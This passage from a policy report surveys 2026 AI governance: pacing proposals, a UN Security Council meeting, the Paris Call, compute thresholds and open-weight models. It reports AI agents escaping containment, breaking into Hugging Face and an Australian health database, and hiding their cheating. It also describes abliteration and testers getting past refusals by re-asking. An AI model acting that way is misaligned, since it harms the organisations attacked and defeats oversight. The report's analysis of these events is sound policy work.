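Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

Altman wanted companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation. He said pacing meant that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. Even a slight slowdown would meet this description. If AI could double the speed of a company's research, the company would meet it by choosing to go only 1.8 times as fast as before.

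Critics asked all of the companies why they didn't slow down if they thought they were moving too fast. The AI Daily Brief called this the most common theme in the negative responses to the July statement. Some opponents also objected to the proposed rules. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, least of all under the company that was winning the race.

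The critics are right that the companies are free to slow down, as OpenAI showed when it paused after the Hugging Face incident. The companies usually reply that any one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slowed down. An agreement to slow down therefore needs penalties, because a company that knows its rival has slowed has even more to gain by speeding up.

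If AI developers believe their own warnings, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that sees a serious chance that racing will kill everyone, including its own staff, should prefer to slow down whenever its rivals do. It would mainly need to be sure that they really were slowing down, which embedded evaluators could help verify. If a developer had good evidence that its competitors had slowed down and still refused to do the same, outsiders would have reason to doubt how seriously it took the danger.

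### China

Evaluators inside American companies cannot show what Chinese companies are doing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on the day of Coxon's post that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump spoke of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns.

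Bessent's argument works for military competition but is weaker for loss of control, because an AI system that nobody can stop would be a disaster for Americans whichever country built it. Bessent also treats the choice as racing or stopping completely. A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it, and Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

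His own approach to China still faces the security dilemma described earlier. He wanted democratic governments to seek safety agreements with authoritarian ones, but after his essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. Beijing quickly rejected what it saw as a call to curb Chinese AI. Its commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" the day before the July statement.

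The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline would help in an emergency, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

### What the developers have done since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the accord Trump signed with six companies in September encouraged similar steps across the industry. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

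This time Anthropic also slowed part of its own development. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) put the delay in her headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

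These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but small compared with what Amodei says is needed. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shorter period. Gaining one of the extra years he wrote about in September would take nearly nine six-week delays. He still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

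OpenAI's clearest slowdowns, the pause after the Hugging Face incident and the slower development of Astra in August, were short and came before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and five days later revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is also hard to reconcile with the company's lobbying. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

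## The UN Security Council meeting and the Paris Call

On 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. The Council deals with threats to international peace, and five of its 15 members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a resolution. King Charles had hosted a gathering on AI at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

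Britain organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

### What the speakers asked for

In 2023 Sunak had described loss of control as an unlikely possibility, but the speakers in New York could point to events that summer. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages for programmers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models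 reached other organisations' systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Amodei himself said the agents at Hugging Face were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. The incidents therefore gave the Council good evidence of the behaviour that worried the speakers, but not of how much damage it could cause.

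Speaking as co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio complained that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". He said AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted governments to license frontier AI, agree on what counts as an AI incident and set up a shared way to report one.

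Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." According to Xinhua, he said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. That is a demanding standard for OpenAI, whose chief scientist had described his doubts about alignment and monitoring 17 days earlier. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick ways to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses. None of these would let anyone outside OpenAI rule that its evidence was too weak. But he also said, according to Reuters, that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

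Amodei called AI, if people managed it poorly, "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed three kinds of cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to check that others are keeping their promises;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

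A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would add little by itself, because most states have already promised in a 1972 treaty not to develop biological weapons by any means. That treaty has no inspectors, so the proposal for checking whether states keep their promises matters more. None of the three proposals was the slowdown Amodei had called for in his essay. He may have thought it pointless to ask for one in a body where the United States has a veto.

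Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, spoke by video. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents did in such incidents. He thought the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which could give attackers an edge over defenders and put a handful of companies and countries far ahead of all the others. He also warned against describing AI as though it were human and against science-fiction imagery, arguing that frightened people make poor decisions about technology. He recommended more open-source AI, which Hugging Face hosts as part of its business.

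### How the governments answered

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age, the kind of imagery Delangue disliked. The governments disagreed more about who should make the rules than about whether AI was dangerous.

| Government | What worried it | Who should make the rules |
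|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities growing faster than people can understand and control them; easier access to knowledge for cyber, biological and chemical attacks | States together, within the UN |
| Britain | The danger the developers themselves describe | Governments, through one set of global standards |
| United States | Worries about control, which it did not think justified a pause | No new global structure |
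| China | Misuse by terrorists and criminals, arms races, unequal access | The UN, with a larger say for developing countries |
| Russia | Loss of human control over what AI does | Each state for itself, with talks only between governments and by consensus |

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, accepted the companies' warnings most fully. He told the Council that the developers were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." According to Shang and Tan, he wanted governments to make AI companies open about what they do, and thought countries would gain the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated.

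Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. He warned that talks between countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

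The Council was unlikely to pass binding rules, because the United States and Russia both opposed putting AI under a global authority and both have a veto. France may not have expected binding rules. But the heads of two frontier developers asked for international safeguards at a public meeting, which makes it harder for a government to claim later that it was not warned.

Some poorer countries took the warnings seriously too. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, said, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe." This is some evidence that developing countries care about more than getting access to AI.

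Much of that week's talk of "human control", though, concerned autonomous weapons. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, feared that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots". A drone that picks its own target may be doing what its designers and commanders intended, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were doing what nobody had told them to do. Governments can address the first problem by forbidding soldiers to delegate the decision to kill, but such an order does not address a system that ignores orders. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who co-founded an AI accountability non-profit, thought the talk of killer robots hid the plainer question of who authorised a machine to choose a target and who answers for the result.

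### How the Chinese government describes the danger

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, divided the risks of AI into those within the technology and those from its use. Xinhua reported that he wanted better supervision, emergency response and cross-border cooperation for both. Most of his examples were risks from use. He called for a crackdown on terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs that misuse AI, and asked states to avoid arms races and strategic misjudgements and to ensure that humans make the final decision.

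He spent at least as much time on access to AI. He said AI was the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He objected to exclusive "little circles" of countries that force others to choose sides, and said they could split technical standards, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security. He recommended open-source AI, the approach Chinese developers have mostly followed. China has also helped set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

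Chinese officials had used much the same language a year earlier. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ma said countries urgently needed to agree on governing AI so that it would be "for good and for all". At another Council debate on 24 November 2026, Fu warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He named no country, but he was obviously referring to American limits on chip sales.

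In these speeches, as Chinese state media and the ministry reported them, the officials did not mention extinction or an AI system seizing power. This does not show that the Chinese government dismisses such risks. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which used the word "catastrophic", and the risks that Fu said arise within the technology could include loss of control. A diplomat who wants other countries to buy or download Chinese models also has little reason to discuss how those models might go wrong. Similarly, an American company asking for chip controls has reason to emphasize what China might do with the chips.

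### The agreement between Trump and Xi

President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The Center on International Cooperation described the result as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The hotline the White House has since been setting up would put the deal into practice.

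Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an agent built by an American company escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. To the Chinese government this would look like an American attack, and it might retaliate before anyone had worked out what had happened. An early call from Washington explaining that nobody had ordered the intrusion might prevent retaliation, if the Chinese government believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

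The mechanism depends on each government learning of an incident in time. OpenAI would have to notice that its agent had escaped and tell American officials, who would have to be willing to admit it to a rival, perhaps revealing what the model could do. A government might also try to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Still, the mechanism was more than the two countries had agreed to in the Council chamber. It was also compatible with Trump's refusal to accept controls, because a duty to report incidents does not limit what anyone may build.

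### The G7 ministers in October

The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, with France in the chair. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair's statement on frontier models covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as well as deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

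The ministers discussed how developers could find and reduce these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. They also saw a need for the G7 countries to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. They intended to use existing work for most of this, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Developers in that process voluntarily publish reports on how they follow a code of conduct. Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round in April 2025, and 31 did so in October 2026.

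The ministers considered only one new body, a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work during serious incidents involving frontier models, and did not decide to create it. Four separate groups currently share the subject, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

The United States took part in this meeting, so its government is evidently willing to discuss loss of control with allies. It is harder to judge how much the government agreed with the wording, because the host writes a chair's statement as a summary and the other ministers do not have to sign it.

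### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call. Unlike the 2025 Paris statement, the Call is entirely about frontier models. The signatories presented safety as a foundation for "safe adoption". This let them return to the subject of the Bletchley summit while keeping the economic ambitions of the Paris and New Delhi summits.

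They cited several earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The call is probably the appeal for international control of AI that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. More than 20 countries joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to NTB's *Burnham*.

The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". Governments at Bletchley had written only of "unintended issues of control". The signatories will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarks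 and results.

A common way of measuring danger would be useful. Each developer now tests for danger in its own way, so an outsider can rarely tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. But the signatories of the Paris Call agreed only to measure danger in the same way. They set no thresholds for severe risk, although the governments at Seoul had promised in May 2024 to develop shared ones.

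The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. How strict this commitment is depends on the country. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US government's framework for frontier models is voluntary and unpublished.

Governments also recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The Australian incident shows why, since an American company's agent got into an Australian government's data. The signatories did not say who should be responsible.

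Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They committed more cautiously to supporting outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". This wording allows a company that already has some outside testing to do no more. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised more in September, when they agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

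The developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. They mention "abliteration", a technique for finding the pattern inside a model that makes it refuse requests and deleting it from the weights. They want to address this risk without losing the benefits of open-weight models, but do not say how.

The developers also promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping models "within their control", even while a model is in training or used only inside the company. Covering models before release is the most valuable part of the promise. Most rules for frontier models apply when a company releases one, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

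This promise requires a company to be able to stop a model but doesn't specify when it must do so. The Seoul commitments did, at least in principle, through each company's own thresholds. The words "within their control" also exclude the hardest cases. Mistral cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and no developer can easily switch off an agent that has copied itself to somebody else's computers. The clause should work well for a misbehaving model that is still where its developer deployed it, when stopping it is easiest.

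Governments, researchers and developers committed to sharing information and building early warning systems, covering serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and earlier signs that serious harm may be coming. The early signs are particularly important for extreme risks, because a report written after an uncontrollable catastrophe would be of little use.

The signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no time limit for a report and gave no definition of a serious incident, although Bengio had asked the Council for one. Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, who will get secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Jacob Coxon made his warning public by resigning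 from Anthropic, but employees who want to keep their jobs need another way to raise concerns.

The Paris Call refers to "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks", and does not use the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". This language is milder than that of the Bletchley Declaration, but the Paris Call is much more explicit about how the harm might happen and what developers should do.

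### Who signed and who did not

The published lists do not match. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc, writing on 10 November, counted six countries and ten companies.

| | Both lists | Dutch list only | Stanciuc's list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None |
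| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None | Sakana AI |

Late confirmations by governments may explain some of the difference, but they would not explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the Dutch list. Several research groups also supported the text, including LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation.

The United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence is the most surprising, because Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had proposed compulsory testing for frontier models only four months earlier. Germany and Italy are the other G7 members on neither list, though Germany had joined the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September. So a missing signature does not prove that a government or company is unworried.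 But the Call leaves out the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and covers only two of the three companies whose leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement.

### Does the Call lack force?

According to CeSIA, a French safety group, the Paris Call has no penalties, no body to check on signatories, and no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines, which even the voluntary Seoul commitments had.

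Macron wrote on the day that he had obtained commitments from everyone, and that he wanted safety "guaranteed" by each participant's commitment. He was not replying to CeSIA, but he was relying on the participants to keep their own promises, whereas CeSIA wanted somebody to enforce them.

The record of earlier promises favors CeSIA's side of this argument. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, nobody could hold it to the old version. The Call could still lead to binding rules, since California turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty and a legislator in Ottawa or Oslo now has a text to start from. But binding rules would require new laws, and the American and Chinese governments would not have to pass any.

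### The argument over global institutions

The American government had been preparing its case since the summer. In 2026 the United States holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, whose leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Before a preparatory meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press the members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attended that meeting, and Elon Musk joined by video.

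Stan points out that the Americans were trying to prevent new bodies that could write rules, and were not offering rules of their own. The G20 cannot compel countries, but governments cite its agreed language when they act domestically, so a sentence against new institutions could have lasting effects. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

The American administration used export controls in June to force two frontier models off the market, so its position is not that such models are harmless. It wants to keep these decisions for itself, and there are reasonable arguments for that. The most capable models are American, so a global regulator would mostly restrict American companies, perhaps with the votes of governments that want those companies to fall behind. The regulator would also have to learn what the models can do, and some of that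 information would help an attacker. A new treaty body could take years to set up, while Altman and Amodei expect enormous changes within one or two years.

But national control works badly for harm that crosses borders. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that entered an Australian database. Stan also notes that, in the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. This was awkward for Washington because the board is the kind of international body the United States did not want for AI.

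Guterres argued the opposite to the Security Council on 24 November. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, shared ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and eventually an international framework for managing those risks with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. But national regulators did much of that work, so his examples support regulation in general more clearly than regulation through the UN.

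Britain wants something in between. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly on 22 September that people had to listen when the AI industry itself warned of a threat to humanity. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global principles and standards, based on its ties with the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil, and said it would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on them.

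Burnham's plan could survive even if the Americans get the wording they want in Miami, because common standards do not necessarily need a new institution. Existing standards bodies and the national institutes that test AI could do much of the technical work. It would be harder to agree on what happens to a developer that fails the tests, because an international penalty is close to what Kratsios told the Council to avoid.

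The plan is still vague. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, asking whether the presidency would cover the security of AI models, their use in cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 27 November, said the government wanted to address "the most critical risks to drive adoption and enable growth" and would give its full priorities after the Miami summit.

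## Which models carry the risk

The Paris Call, Amodei's proposed tests and California's SB 53 all apply to frontier models. Axios noted in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all targeted "the small class of frontier models" powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risk. Others worry more about models anyone can download, specialised models for designing proteins or genes, or models a company uses internally but has not released.

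### The argument for the frontier

Four months before the Bletchley summit, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for concentrating on frontier models. The group included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that a developer can predict fairly well how a bigger model's overall error rate will fall, but not which particular skills it will gain. Once many people are using the model, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Other people also soon get the same capabilities by downloading, reproducing or stealing the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

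A further argument for watching only the *most* powerful models is that a new dangerous skill will probably appear in them first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. Few companies can afford that much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that renting the computers for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies", but said this might change. A regulator could therefore watch only a few firms.

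Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan depended on training staying expensive. They thought that if millions of people could train a dangerous model, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and protect society against harmful uses.

So far the evidence mostly supports the claim that new dangers appear at the frontier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, and Astra was the first that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. But testers spend most of their time on frontier models, so they would find new dangers there even if cheap models had them too. A dangerous skill that turned up first in a cheap model would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding one would require testing cheap models thoroughly.

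The danger begins when a model gains a harmful capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, and does not lessen when a more capable model is developed.

### How a compute threshold works

Legislators need a rule that lets a company determine whether the law applies to it, preferably before it has built anything. Both the EU and California count the arithmetic operations that computers perform during training.

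In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to show that it does not. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, also lets the Commission designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and change the threshold as technology improves.

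California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives officials no power to add a dangerous model below this threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a start-up with a huge training run but little revenue would have lighter duties.

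Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training computation. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the standard rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

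The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for training compute. That figure is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California law.

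### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, was a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper noted that not every contributor endorsed all of it. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

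Her main evidence was that small models had begun to beat large ones. The 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% over two years.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training computation depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the rule above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same as training a 120-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much computation. Still, Hooker is right that better data and methods let developers build more capable models with less computation, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that.

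Computation at run time is a harder problem. A user can have a finished model reason at length, or make many attempts and keep the best, without adding to the training total. Hooker cited estimates that techniques applied after training can match the gain from using 5 to 20 times as much computation in training. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a more recent study by Lyptus Research. In that study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and tasks of 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

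*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might match those above it by using more computation when it runs. But the paper adds that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. Counting run-time computation toward the legal threshold would not work well, because whether the law covered a model would then depend on how each customer used it.

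Distillation lets a developer train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". In 2023, researchers at Stanford used answers from an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The EU's AI Act partly accounts for the teacher's computation. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes the computation used to generate synthetic data in a model's total, which should cover producing the teacher's answers. The passage does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

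The count can also be unclear. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used for each token gives 3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, while counting all of them gives 9.4 × 10^25, far above the EU's. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the computers perform, but Hooker complained that the policies of 2024 did not specify which to use.

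She proposed a threshold that moves each year to select that year's top models, together with an index based on several measures of risk. The index is a good idea, but the moving threshold would always select only the leading models, even if those behind them had also become dangerous.

### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler argue that more training computation tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Because these are only tendencies, they call computation "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

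Training computation has practical advantages that better measures of danger lack. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the computers can check it without seeing the model. It is also hard to cheat by using less computation, because a developer that does so without improving its methods gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements after training would let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more computation.

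One proposal would exclude computation spent after the main training run from a model's total, since it usually came to about 1%. California's legislators and the EU both count it. Counting it looks safer, because a developer could otherwise move more of its training into the later stages to stay below the threshold.

The reply works if officials can correct the filter. In Europe the Commission can add a model that the threshold missed, but California would have to change its law. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, which wastes testers' time. Governments could find out how often the threshold misses dangerous models by testing a sample of models just below it. If several had serious biological or hacking capabilities, the threshold would be too high or computation would be the wrong measure.

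The rules may also not stay narrow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 81 with more than 10^26, by the end of 2028. Fewer companies than models would be regulated, since one company can produce many models. Even so, governments will have to choose between regulating more and more models and raising the threshold, which would exempt models at least as capable as those they worry about today.

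### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In October 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on a combined measure of hacking ability. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the top-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap in general capability seems shorter. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

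Other researchers have obtained different figures for how far open-weight models trail the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap almost twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones.

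| Who measured | When | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Forum analysis, public tests | 2026 | Various | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis, private tests | 2026 | Various | 8–10 months |

The private tests may be more reliable, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. These figures all exclude closed developers' unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is longer than they show.

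People who fear open-weight models care less about the exact number of months than about what happens once the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies.

The remaining safeguards are weak in practice. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers mostly asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Open models can also be very cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, which did not get as far.

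Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, had built working attacks on Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, and the model used six releases' worth of these fixes to build the attacks. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

This view partly matches that of Anderljung and colleagues, who listed the spread of models among their three reasons for watching the frontier. In both accounts a danger begins in a few companies, but they differ on whether controlling those companies is enough. A government that tests Mythos Preview learns what an open model may be able to do several months later, which gives people time to repair software. But testing gives the government no power over a Chinese developer that later publishes a similar model, or over anyone who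 downloads it.

AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag stayed the same, open models would do so in the autumn of 2026 or soon after. If people whom closed developers had already blocked carried out serious attacks that depended on open models, that would be good evidence that openness adds to the danger. If open models this capable were available for a year or two without a clear rise in damage, fears about openness would look exaggerated, at least for hacking.

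### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

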